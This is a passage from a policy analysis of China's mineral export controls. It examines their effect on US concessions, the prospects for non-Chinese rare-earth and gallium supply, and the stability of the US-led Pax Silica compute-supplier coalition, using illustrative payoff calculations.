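| Japan | about 2,800 | 1,600 | −43.8% |
| Netherlands | about 600 | 1,400 | +121.4% |

The export totals are weak evidence that China punished Japan and the United States and rewarded the Netherlands, because they combine products that differ greatly in price and use. In June 2025 China exported about 3,200 tons of magnets to the whole world, less than the 3,300 tons of all rare-earth products that it sent to the United States alone, so most of the American total must have been other products. Much of it was probably lanthanum and cerium, cheap rare earths that oil refineries and glassmakers use by the ton and that the April controls do not cover. American chipmakers could lose all their yttrium without visibly changing the total.

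The comparison also starts from an unusual month, June 2025, when the April controls were already in force and exporters were catching up after the London talks. Some American buyers may have ordered extra then and needed less a year later. Others may have turned to American plants, which have raised their output.

Resale may also inflate the Dutch figure, since Rotterdam is Europe's largest port. Some of the extra 800 tons could have been resold to buyers whom China would not supply directly.

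Data on single materials, such as the 82% fall in Japan's dysprosium imports, are much clearer evidence that controlled materials became scarce. China's indium exports to the United States fell by 77% in the 14 months from February 2025, while its indium exports worldwide fell by about two-thirds, according to Aaj TV. Even with these figures, it is impossible to tell how much of the decline came from refused licences, delayed licences or orders that buyers never placed.

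### Minerals, tariffs, lobbying or American policy?

The strongest evidence that the mineral controls won a concession is an exchange in which each side suspended a specific measure at the same time and for the same period. A concession is weaker evidence if Washington had other good reasons to make it.

| American concession | Evidence that minerals mattered | Other explanations | Link to minerals |
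|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff cuts, May 2025 | China had begun licensing rare earths in April | Tariffs above 100% were choking trade in both directions | Weak |
| EDA software, July 2025 | Washington restricted it because of slow licences | Lobbying by the software companies | Strong |
| H20 sales, July 2025 | Lutnick and Bessent tied them to the talks | Nvidia's lobbying, competition with Huawei | Moderate |
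| Affiliates rule suspended, November 2025 | Each side suspended its measure for the same year | Cost to exporters of checking who owns their customers | Strong |
| Fentanyl tariff cut, November 2025 | Part of the same truce | Chinese action on drug chemicals, soybean purchases | Weak |
| H200 sales, December 2025 | None direct | Nvidia's lobbying, revenue for the government | Weak |

In both strong cases, Washington removed a measure it had introduced in 2025, which returned China to roughly where it had been at the start of that year. China's controls have thus been better at reversing new restrictions than old ones. New measures are easier to drop because fewer officials, companies and allies have adjusted to them. The United States may also have imposed some of them partly to have something to trade, as it seems to have done with the software restrictions.

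The controls deserve less credit for China's tariff relief than it first appears, because American courts later struck down the emergency tariffs that Washington had reduced in the two deals. China would have gained much of that relief anyway, though later and without knowing in advance how the judges would rule.

The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from that of the mineral controls because shortages cause some of the lobbying. Aaj TV reports that companies short of yttrium and scandium pressed Washington to intervene with Beijing. The chief executive of Coherent, which has 40% of the market for indium phosphide optical components, travelled to Beijing with Trump in May 2026. Coherent needed Chinese indium, so its lobbying was one way China's leverage reached the White House. Nvidia, by contrast, wanted customers in China and would have lobbied for access to them even if China had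 no rare earths.

The way other countries fared suggests that minerals mattered. Japan and the European Union also trade heavily with the United States, but in 2025 they accepted higher American tariffs without retaliating, and Japan promised $550 billion of investment, while China retaliated and got a truce. China also differs in its size, its own tariffs and its purchases of American soybeans, so the difference can't be attributed to minerals alone. But tariffs and lost soybean sales hurt importers and farmers over months, while a shortage of magnets had closed car factories within weeks. Washington also suspended its affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending the October package.

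## How fast can other countries replace Chinese supply?

If current projects stay on schedule, other countries could replace most Chinese gallium by about 2028. They should also have several sources of heavy rare earths by then, though in small amounts. Replacing China's magnets will probably take until the mid-2030s or later.

Each time China uses a chokepoint, it gives buyers a reason to reduce their dependence on Chinese supply. Scarcity raises prices outside China, which makes rival plants more profitable, and governments and manufacturers become willing to pay extra for other suppliers because they fear another cutoff. *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths* (Seth, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, said China's controls had "really put on alert" American allies.

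China can slow the replacement of its supply by keeping shortages mild. Teer (2026), in *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon*, a study for the EU Institute for Security Studies, argues that a complete cutoff would have triggered an all-out push to diversify, and that China instead let most exports recover in late 2025. Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, finds that the April 2025 controls barely reduced China's magnet exports for the full year, but that its exports of heavy rare-earth oxides fell. A carmaker that can still buy Chinese magnets has little reason to pay for a new magnet factory, and anyone who builds one has trouble getting heavy rare earths such as dysprosium.

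Refining concentration does not always fall after a supply scare. The IEA reports that it generally rose in 2025, with rare earths the main exception. Across the other minerals the IEA tracks, the leading refining country's average share rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

### Japan after 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat rammed two Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. Industry officials soon reported that rare earths bound for Japan were stuck in Chinese ports. Japan released the captain on 24 September, but shipments did not fully recover until 29 November, according to the NATO-linked research centre StratCom COE.

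It is still unclear whether the Chinese government ordered the stoppage. A commerce ministry official said at the time that "Everything is going on as normal" (IndustryWeek's *China Denies Blocking Rare Earth Exports to Japan* (2010)). Ifri, a French research institute, noted that China had cut its 2010 export quota by 40% and that exporters had nearly used it up, so shipments might have fallen anyway. But the quota does not easily explain why shipments to Japan recovered in November, before the next year's quota began. Japan found it hard to complain to the WTO without a published order, according to Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China's rare-earth policy* (2010).

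Rare-earth prices rose roughly tenfold over the following year. Japan's government budgeted about ¥100 billion, then worth $1.2 billion, for new mines, recycling, reserves and research into using less rare-earth material. In 2011 its resources agency, JOGMEC, and the trading company Sojitz financed Lynas, an Australian company then opening a rare-earth mine. Some glass makers replaced cerium oxide in their polishing powders with zirconium compounds, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012), and electronics companies worked on recovering magnets from old disk drives and air conditioners. The IEA reports that Japan's demand for rare earths is now 30% below its 2010 level.

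China supplied 82% of Japan's rare-earth imports in 2010 and roughly 60% in the early 2020s. Japan's total use of rare earths also fell by about 30% over that period, so the amount it bought from China fell by about half.

Most of that improvement was in light rare earths. Lynas did not separate dysprosium or terbium until 2025, so Japan still depended on China for nearly all of its heavy rare earths, which it ran short of in 2026.

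The American response to China's 2010 restrictions on rare earth exports failed. High prices had persuaded investors to back Molycorp's reopening of the Mountain Pass mine in California, as well as Lynas's project, but prices collapsed as Chinese output grew. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, while Lynas survived with long-term support from the Japanese government.

### From ore to magnets

The IEA projects that demand outside China will grow by 50% by 2035, and it compares future supply with that demand. The second column of the table counts only existing plants and their planned expansions, and the third adds other announced projects. Both columns are in tons of magnet rare earths.

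| Stage | Share of 2035 demand covered | Capacity in 2035 with announced projects |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | about 50% | over 50,000 tons |
| Refining | about 25% | under 40,000 tons |
| Metal, alloys and magnets | well under 20% for magnets | about 18,000 tons |

If nothing more were built, these countries would have to send much of their ore to China for processing. The IEA estimates that closing the gaps would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, nearly half of it for refining and a third for magnets.

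The next table lists some of the main projects, including those for gallium and germanium. The dates come from Teer, except those for MP Materials, which now runs Mountain Pass. Those come from Griffin (2026), *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

| Project | Product | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Dysprosium and terbium | Already producing |
| Lynas, Malaysia | More heavy rare earths, including yttrium | By mid-2027 |
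| MP, California | Dysprosium and terbium | Late 2026 |
| MP, California | Samarium and gadolinium | First half of 2028 |
| MP, Independence plant, Texas | Magnets for General Motors, then Apple | Late 2026, then 2027 |
| MP, 10X plant, Texas | Magnets | Late 2028 |
| Alcoa, Western Australia | Gallium, 100 tons a year | 2026, but likely to slip |
| Metlen, Greece | Gallium, 50 tons a year | 2027, full output in 2028 |
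| Korea Zinc, Tennessee | Germanium, gallium and antimony | In phases from 2029 |

Other countries have made the most progress in mining, but ores differ in how much dysprosium they contain. MP mined 50,692 tons of rare earths in 2025, measured as oxides. Its ore is mainly bastnaesite, in which dysprosium makes up about 0.03% of the rare earths on average, according to Sanderson's paper. At that grade, MP could recover at most about 15 tons of dysprosium a year from its own ore. Japan alone imported about 70 tons in the first half of 2024. MP can produce more for a while because it has several hundred tons of richer material in stock.

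Monazite, the type of ore Lynas mines, has about 20 times as much dysprosium on average. The largest source of heavy rare earths is clay in Myanmar, which Chinese refiners depend on. Sanderson considers this dependence a strategic weakness for China, though other countries could exploit it only if they had somewhere outside China to process the clay.

Separation of neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals, is growing quickly outside China. MP Materials (2026) reports that it produced 2,599 tons of mixed neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) oxide in 2025, twice as much as in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 it produced 1,018 tons, a rate of about 4,000 tons a year. That is about 80% of the 5,000 tons a year that JOGMEC and Sojitz have agreed to buy from Lynas for Japanese industry.

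Heavy rare earths are at a much earlier stage. Teer found no commercial-scale refining of them outside China when the April 2025 controls began. MP had aimed to start large-scale production by mid-2026 but now expects to start in the fourth quarter. Its chief operating officer warned that a minor disruption in the separation equipment can take weeks to work through. Lynas reserves 75% of its heavy rare earths for Japan, so other countries will compete for the rest.

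The only company outside Asia that turns the oxides into metal is Less Common Metals in England, which the American company USA Rare Earth now owns. USA Rare Earth and MP are on MOFCOM's restricted list, so they cannot count on buying controlled Chinese materials while they expand.

Magnet-making is the furthest from replacing Chinese supply. MP plans to make about 10,000 tons of magnets a year once both of its Texas plants reach full capacity. China exported about 6,100 tons in August 2025 alone, so a year of MP's output would replace about seven weeks of Chinese exports at that rate. MP expects its sales to stay modest until the second half of 2027, partly because customers will use up their existing supplies first. It says the 10X plant's planned output is fully contracted, so it should have no trouble finding buyers later. From 1 January 2027, US law will also bar the Pentagon from buying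 most magnets with Chinese material or processing in their supply chain.

### Gallium, germanium and stockpiles

A few plants could greatly increase the supply of gallium outside China. The Alcoa and Metlen projects would together produce 150 tons a year, almost 90% of the 169 tons that countries outside China had available in 2022.

The Australian project is running late. Teer expected production to start in 2026, but according to Pao, the US Defense Department did not announce its $174 million investment to help build the plant until 31 August 2026. Raw gallium must also be refined to ultra-high purity before chipmakers can use it. The IEA reports that only one or two specialised companies supply the equipment for this refining and for making gallium-based chips.

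Germanium will probably take longer. Korea Zinc plans to begin full construction of its $7.4 billion smelter in 2027. The EU has given priority status to a germanium refining project by Belgium's Umicore, but Teer found that the project had received no state aid.

Stockpiles could cover part of the gap until these plants open. The IEA estimates that storing a year's worth of exposed imports of magnet rare earths for all countries outside China would have a net cost of about $200 million. For 11 high-risk materials, it would be less than $900 million a year. Getting the material is harder than paying to store it, because Chinese licensing discourages stockpiling, and buying from the limited supply elsewhere would raise prices for companies that need the material now. Governments could have stocked up much more cheaply before 2023, and their next good opportunity may come when the new plants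 produce more than their customers need.

### Why investors hold back

Yttrium costs about 125 times as much outside China as inside it, but this gap is an unreliable incentive to build a refinery because it depends on Chinese licensing. If MOFCOM approved enough exports, the gap could close within months, while a refinery takes years to build and must recover its cost over a decade or more. MP itself does not expect today's unusually high prices for some medium and heavy rare earths to last.

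Chinese producers can also push prices down by selling more. Teer cites an estimate that China stockpiled about 948 tons of gallium between 2005 and 2020. If it still has that much, it could supply the rest of the world at the 2022 rate for more than five years from that stockpile alone. Two state-owned groups control China's rare-earth mining and refining, and subsidies let them sell at prices that would bankrupt a private competitor.

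New producers also struggle to sign up customers. Buyers want proof that a plant can meet their specifications before they commit to a long contract, but banks want to see the contract before they lend. The chief executive of Solvay, a Belgian chemical company that separates rare earths in France, told a Dutch newspaper that it could refine all 17 rare earths for Europe, but not profitably at commercial scale without state support.

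These risks help explain why investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025, even as many prices rose. Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion that year, more than four times as much as in 2023, but the IEA notes that they have paid out much less.

### How a price floor works

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP and to guarantee it at least $110 per kilogram of NdPr for ten years. If the benchmark market price in a quarter is lower, the government pays the difference:

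payment = ($110 − benchmark price) × kilograms covered

Suppose MP sells 1,000 tons in a quarter, about what it sells now. If the benchmark price is $100 per kilogram, the government pays MP $10 per kilogram, or $10 million for the quarter. If Chinese producers then drive the price down to $50, the payment rises to $60 per kilogram, which is $60 million a quarter or $240 million a year. MP receives $110 per kilogram in both cases, so the price cut does not threaten its survival.

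The payments have fallen as prices have risen. MP Materials reports that it was owed $51.0 million for the fourth quarter of 2025 and $42.3 million for the first quarter of 2026. For the fourth quarter of 2026, it expects a market price of about $100 per kilogram and payments of roughly $8 per kilogram, or about $8 million on 1,000 tons. The payments also cover material that MP stores, so dividing them by its sales does not give the subsidy per kilogram.

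A price war would cost Chinese refiners much more than the American government, because the refiners sell far more NdPr than MP does. But most of their customers are Chinese magnet makers, who would gain from cheaper material, so China as a whole would lose less than its refiners would. Chinese magnets would also become even harder to compete with.

Lynas, by contrast, has a promise from JOGMEC and Sojitz to pay at least $110 per kilogram until 2038. If the market price fell to $50, the two buyers would have to resell the material at a loss or charge Japanese magnet makers more than Chinese ones pay. A neodymium magnet is roughly 30% rare earth by weight, so the extra $60 would add about $18 to the cost of a kilogram of magnets. A carmaker could easily afford that, since the IEA estimates that even tripling rare-earth prices would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1%. But it would still have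 a reason to buy the cheaper Chinese magnet.

A price floor for oxide therefore keeps a refinery open but doesn't make the next factory in the chain competitive. Teer proposes a joint price floor for Europe and its partners, combined with tariffs and government purchasing rules that favour their materials. Buyers would then pay part of the cost, which the IEA compares to an insurance premium.

### How much China's technology controls slow rivals

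China banned exports of rare-earth processing technology in 2023, and its suspended October 2025 package would also limit equipment and technical help. The 2023 ban has not stopped separation elsewhere. MP has since doubled its NdPr output, and Lynas has begun separating heavy rare earths. Solvay's difficulty is cost rather than a lack of know-how.

The controls do more damage in metal and magnet production, where other countries have lost much of their expertise. Magnet makers use grain boundary diffusion to spread dysprosium or terbium along the surfaces of the tiny crystals in a magnet, which gives it the same heat resistance with less of the scarce metal. The IEA found only one supplier of the equipment outside China, with a reported price more than ten times higher and a longer wait. A factory without this equipment needs more dysprosium for each magnet, which worsens the material shortage.

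Magnet presses, separation cells and furnaces for making metal are also hard to find, and some orders take several years to fill. The controls probably delay a new magnet industry by years, but they can't do so indefinitely. Japan already makes magnets, and equipment makers outside China will have more reason to expand as customers lose access to Chinese machines.

### When will supply be secure?

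Forecasts range from 2030 to well after 2035. An EUISS report announced by Teer was optimistic, finding that Europe and its partners could end their dependence on China for gallium, germanium and rare earths by 2030 if they adopted nine more policies. By May 2026 Teer was much less hopeful. He still expected most American and Japanese projects to reduce dependence before 2030, but concluded that current efforts would not replace the volume or range of Chinese supply within ten years. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* predicts that most projects will not reach scale until around 2035. Sanderson considers complete separation impossible because nobody can reliably identify which imported products contain Chinese rare earths.

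These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the 2030 date assumes policies that governments have mostly not adopted, while the later dates assume no such policies. The forecasts also cover whole economies, and chipmakers and their suppliers need far less material than carmakers and can pay more for it. MP's planned 10,000 tons of magnets would meet lithography companies' needs many times over, and a modest amount of yttrium from Lynas could keep etching machines supplied. If governments gave these uses priority, China could lose much of its leverage over AI hardware several years before it lost its leverage over carmakers. It would lose the leverage it gets from gallium first, then from yttrium and dysprosium if Lynas and MP kept to their schedules.

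### China's race to replace foreign chips

China is also trying to end its own dependence on foreign chips. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC had no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so it used older ones and exposed some layers several times, which takes longer and tends to ruin more chips. Huawei also designs AI processors. Nvidia sells millions of its own each year, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year.

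Chinese companies make competitive machines for etching and for depositing thin films, but lithography is much harder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, which could generate the light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Mass production would probably take longer. ASML shipped its first demonstration extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2006, and its customers started mass-producing chips with the technology only around 2019. China may be faster because it knows the method works and can hire engineers who have worked on it.

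Chinese officials seem willing to accept weaker chips in the meantime, since their resistance to Nvidia's H20 and H200 protected sales for Huawei and other domestic designers. But Chinese developers have kept renting advanced chips abroad, a practice the United States considered important enough to restrict in November 2026.

Mineral producers have an easier task than chipmakers because the standard they must meet stays the same. Dysprosium that meets a magnet maker's specifications today will still meet them in 2030, whereas a Chinese processor released in 2030 will have to compete with that year's best American one. Refining also depends mostly on money, equipment and practice, while extreme-ultraviolet lithography requires thousands of precise parts that only a few companies can make.

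Delay therefore favours the United States and its allies in chipmaking materials, as long as they keep funding new plants even when Chinese supply is plentiful and cheap. If a long truce lowered prices and governments cut their support, the new plants could fail as Molycorp did. China can use the same years to improve its chips, and once it has better ones, it will probably still be able to threaten foreign car factories.

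## Do China's chokepoints make a compute-supplier club without China unstable?

China's chokepoints do little to destabilize the current club, because its members have promised so little that few have a reason to leave. They would strain a club with binding controls much more, because an exposed member would give up sales to China and also risk losing its supply of magnets or yttrium. Whether that member stayed would depend largely on how much of the supply risk the less exposed members agreed to share.

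### Pax Silica's members

Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, began at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed the founding declaration at the launch, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026): the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that the Netherlands, home of ASML, attended the summit and that Taiwan, home of TSMC, sent guests, but neither signed the declaration at the launch.

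Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Greece joined Pax Silica in January 2026 and India in February, according to Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026). The EU joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Netherlands and Germany announced the same week that they were joining, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to follow, according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026). ITIF counted 25 signatories in August, and news reports in November put the number at 27.

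On 15 November 2026 ten governments, the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the two categories of assets the declaration aims to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials, know-how and production inputs that could give a hostile country a military advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, power networks and digital platforms. The ten also proposed working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security.

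Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the AI supply-chain security declaration within days, according to a Financial Times report summarized in 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Without the Netherlands and Taiwan, the signatories would lack both ASML and TSMC.

### What the members have promised

In the founding declaration, the members say they will reduce "coercive dependencies" and give trusted partners access to AI technology. They also see a need to coordinate how they enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which leaves each government to decide what those policies are.

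凤凰网 reports that the San Francisco signatories went further by agreeing on definitions, but they have no common control list and no binding joint limits on exports to China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that the agreement creates no automatic tariffs or trade bans. Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts Pax Silica with the Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to sell advanced chips to most of the world. Pax Silica instead offers partners access to American technology, so far without licensing requirements.

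American chip controls, by contrast, are law, and a company that breaks them risks fines and prosecution. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who called these controls the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. But the paper points out that the controls include no way to check where a chip goes after it is sold or who uses it through a cloud service.

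The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would extend American restrictions on chipmaking equipment to allied suppliers such as ASML, Nikon and Canon. Companies that did not comply could lose access to American technology, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Dutch and Japanese governments both restricted chipmaking tools in 2023 without a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees by consensus on lists of dual-use goods. CSIS therefore goes too far when it objects that neither government can impose controls beyond Wassenaar's. But each would need its own legislation or regulations for a wider set of controls, which would take time.

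Pax Silica also has little money so far. In March 2026 the US State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The department also invited bids for a system that would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to find suspicious shipments. The system would start in Panama and be worth up to $50 million.

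### Objections in Europe, Asia and China

France has been the EU member most critical of Pax Silica. It described the initiative as an attempt to colonize Europe, according to *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Paris and several other capitals asked whether joining would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands supported joining. The Commission settled the matter after consulting the State Department, confirming that the declaration is a political statement without legal force.

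Projects have also met opposition in countries that would host them. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed hub the size of about 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

Chinese officials and commentators object to China's exclusion. A foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticized closed "small circles". Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) predicts that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation. Ding Chun, who heads a European studies centre at Fudan University, told Tao that Europe could face American restrictions on its chip industry. He doubted that Pax Silica would become an efficient and stable framework, because Washington doesn't treat its allies as equals and the declaration isn't enforceable.

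Ding's two criticisms are in tension, because a text that nobody can enforce cannot itself restrict European companies. It could still restrict them indirectly if Washington used the working groups to press members into adopting U.S. rules, which is close to what France fears.

### Proposals for a stricter club

Researchers have proposed clubs that would demand much more of their members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a Secure Compute Agreement, in which countries that accept rules on large-scale AI computing would keep access to the best chips and other countries would lose it. The paper argues that chips are easier to guard than nuclear materials. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one supplier.

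It predicts that excluded countries will respond by smuggling chips, finding algorithms that need less computing power and building their own supply chains. These are all ways to cope with losing access to the club's chips. China could also hurt the club's own factories by withholding yttrium or tungsten. Chips are easy to guard because their supply is concentrated, but the supply of heavy rare earths is also concentrated, and China controls it.

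In "Chips for Peace", published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Cullen O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its democratic allies make three commitments: to regulate their own frontier AI, to share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and to coordinate so that outsiders cannot undercut the first two. The plan depends on the allies' lead in AI supply chains, which covers chip design and manufacturing but not the refining of the materials they require.

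Kilcrease and Gertz, of the Center for a New American Security, propose a "chips club" for mature chips, the older, simpler chips used in cars and appliances. Members would set common tariffs that favour one another's chips, tell each other about subsidies and coordinate limits on investment in China's excess capacity. Kilcrease and Gertz worry that China will sell too many chips too cheaply. The Nexperia dispute showed the opposite danger, that China can stop selling mature chips that carmakers need.

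*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already warned of some of these responses, listing worse geopolitical tension and stronger incentives for domestic chipmakers among the drawbacks of restricting access to computing power.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims instead for global participation. Its coalition would limit the scale of AI training, monitor chips, and use sanctions and controls on chips and manufacturing inputs to pressure countries that refused to join. If China joined, its minerals would add to this pressure. The hard part would be getting China to accept the limits and inspections.

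### When does a member stay?

A club is stable if no member would gain by leaving or by cheating, which here means staying in the club while selling China what the others withhold. A simple condition for staying is:

benefit + help from partners > chance of a Chinese cutoff × loss from a cutoff

The benefit is what a country gains from a year of membership, minus the sales to China it gives up. The chance of a cutoff includes only the risk that membership adds. China's 2026 restrictions on supplies to Japan, for example, don't count, because they were over Taiwan and Japan could not have avoided them by leaving a chip club.

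This example uses two invented members. The large one designs chips and has varied suppliers, so it gains $10 billion a year from the club and would lose $40 billion in a cutoff. The small one makes chipmaking tools and cars and buys nearly all its magnets from China. It gains $4 billion a year and would lose $60 billion. The table shows each member's net gain in billions of dollars a year.

| Situation | Large member | Small member |
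|---|---|---|
| Each faces a 10% chance of a cutoff | 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 6 | 4 − 0.1 × 60 = −2 |
| China threatens only the small member, with a 20% chance | 10 | 4 − 0.2 × 60 = −8 |
| The same threat, with a shared stockpile that halves losses | 10 − 1 = 9 | 4 − 0.2 × 30 = −2 |
| The same threat and stockpile, plus $3 billion of help | 9 − 3 = 6 | −2 + 3 = 1 |

If China threatens both members equally, the small member leaves even though the two together gain $4 billion. If China threatens only the small member, the two still gain $2 billion together, but the large member would have to pay its partner more than $8 billion of its own $10 billion gain to keep it in the club. If the large member also pays $1 billion a year for the stockpile, the payment needed to keep its partner falls to just over $2 billion. This leaves the large member about $5 billion better off than it would be without the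 stockpile.

A shared stockpile is also cheaper than separate ones. Suppose the large member uses 300 tons of a material a year and the small one uses 200. Separate six-month reserves would total 250 tons. If China cut off only one member at a time, a shared reserve of 150 tons could supply either for six months. If it cut off both, the same reserve would last 3.6 months.

Cheating is harder to prevent than leaving. Suppose the small member gives up $2 billion of sales in China to follow the rules. If it made those sales secretly and China spared it in return, it would gain $9 billion a year: the $4 billion benefit, the $3 billion of help and the $2 billion of sales. It gains only $1 billion by following the rules. If expulsion were the only penalty, its partners would have to catch it about nine times in ten to deter cheating. If they could also impose a $9 billion penalty, a 45% chance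 of detection would be enough.

Governments would struggle to hide some kinds of cheating. A lithography machine fills several trucks and needs regular service from its maker, so partners would notice one in a Chinese factory. Chips, however, are small and easy to smuggle. A government could also cheat openly by approving more licences or allowing more repairs than its partners would, and then disputing what the rules required.

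The club can't easily do without a member that makes something essential. CSIS (2025) names the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as holders of key chokepoints, and the MIT Center for International Studies argues that Washington cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment. If the small member in the example were the only maker of a necessary machine, its exit would cost the large member most of its $10 billion. That would give the small member a strong bargaining position and the large member a strong reason to pay it to stay.

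### When would China carry out a threat?

A threat to cut off a member is credible only if China would gain from carrying it out:

chance that it works × value of success > lost sales + cost of faster substitution + cost of retaliation

Suppose that breaking the small member away from the club is worth $5 billion to China, and a cutoff has a 40% chance of achieving it. The expected gain is $2 billion. If China loses $0.3 billion in sales and $1.2 billion in future leverage because buyers find other suppliers sooner, the cutoff costs $1.5 billion and the threat is credible. If the club would also retaliate at a cost to China of $1 billion, the total rises to $2.5 billion and the threat is not credible. A stockpile could have the same effect if it cut the chance of success to 20%, because the expected gain would fall to $1 billion, less than the $1.5 billion a cutoff costs without retaliation.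 A cutoff would then be less likely, and the small member would need less help.

China would lose little in sales by refusing to export minerals, especially if it refused only one country. Substitution would hurt it more, and some of that harm would come even if China never carried out the threat, because buyers who hear it start looking for other suppliers.

China may also accept a loss in one dispute to make its next threat more believable. It kept pressuring Japan after failing to change Tokyo's position, which is hard to explain by the value of that dispute alone. The condition is therefore more useful for judging which threats would do China little harm to carry out than for predicting what Beijing will do.

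### Punishing one member at a time

Export licensing lets China put a different level of pressure on each country. Public data suggest that China's exports of controlled products to Japan fell by 43% in the first two months of the 2026 restrictions, and rare-earth shipments by 78%, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. In April 2026, China issued regulations that combine its export controls and anti-sanctions rules in a single framework for supply-chain security.

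India's case shows that China can also use supplies to limit cooperation between other countries. India gets 80–90% of its rare-earth magnets and related materials from China, and Chinese magnet exports to India fell to a five-year low in May 2025. Business Standard reports that China later resumed sales on the condition that Indian buyers certify they would not re-export the material to the United States, and the buyers complied.

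Club members would face unequal risks. ASML earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2025, compared with roughly 16% in the United States, so the Netherlands could lose both export income and materials. South Korea's memory makers have factories in China and depend on one-year waivers to bring in foreign lithography machines. EU countries still make their own export control decisions. CSIS thinks this could expose the Netherlands to retaliation even when other members support its policy.

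Unequal exposure need not break the club if members can compensate each other. In the example, the two members' combined gains always exceed their combined losses. But real governments would have to agree on how exposed each one is, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its own exposure. Paying for another country's losses is also hard to defend to voters. Washington has recently raised tariffs on its allies instead, which makes the "help" in the condition negative.

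### Side deals by the United States

The United States, the club's leading member, can also weaken it by relaxing its own controls on China, as it did by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200. At a briefing where he presented the new coalition, Pax Silica's leader, Helberg, also defended sales of some Nvidia chips to China, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

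*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that China's rare-earth controls frightened Washington into a détente over technology. If that is right, China has already won from the United States, the club's strongest member, some of the concessions it might otherwise seek from weaker members. However, there is little direct evidence that minerals led to the H200 decision, and Washington tightened its rules on rented computing power in November 2026.

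Whatever the motive, such deals reduce what allies gain from the club. CSIS reports that allies fear being "left holding the bag" if they adopt a control and the United States then reverses course. Suppose the small member's $4 billion benefit comes from keeping China's chip industry behind. If the large member sells China enough chips to halve that benefit, the small member still gives up its own sales and faces the same risk of a cutoff. Even with the stockpile and the $3 billion of help, its net gain of $1 billion becomes a net loss of $1 billion.

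A side deal can also help the other members. The October 2025 truce, for example, spared European and Japanese companies China's new rare-earth rules as well. But they had no say in it and cannot count on the next deal to protect them. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that the United States has not settled what its chip controls should achieve. That makes it hard for allies to estimate the benefit of a US-led club.

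### Can members wait for the leverage to fade?

Members have a reason to put up with pressure if they expect it to weaken, as it should when more plants open outside China. Suppose the small member faces a 10% chance of a cutoff each year, with no stockpile or help, and its possible loss falls from $60 billion in the first year to $45 billion, $30 billion and $15 billion in the next three. Its expected yearly results are then −$2 billion, −$0.5 billion, $1 billion and $2.5 billion. Over four years it can expect to gain $1 billion by staying, although a government facing an election in the second year might not wait.

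China can make the same forecast. If it expects its leverage to shrink, it has a reason to use that leverage early, when the small member would lose the most. The new plants would also mainly serve the first customers to sign contracts, so China's leverage over some members would fade sooner than over others.

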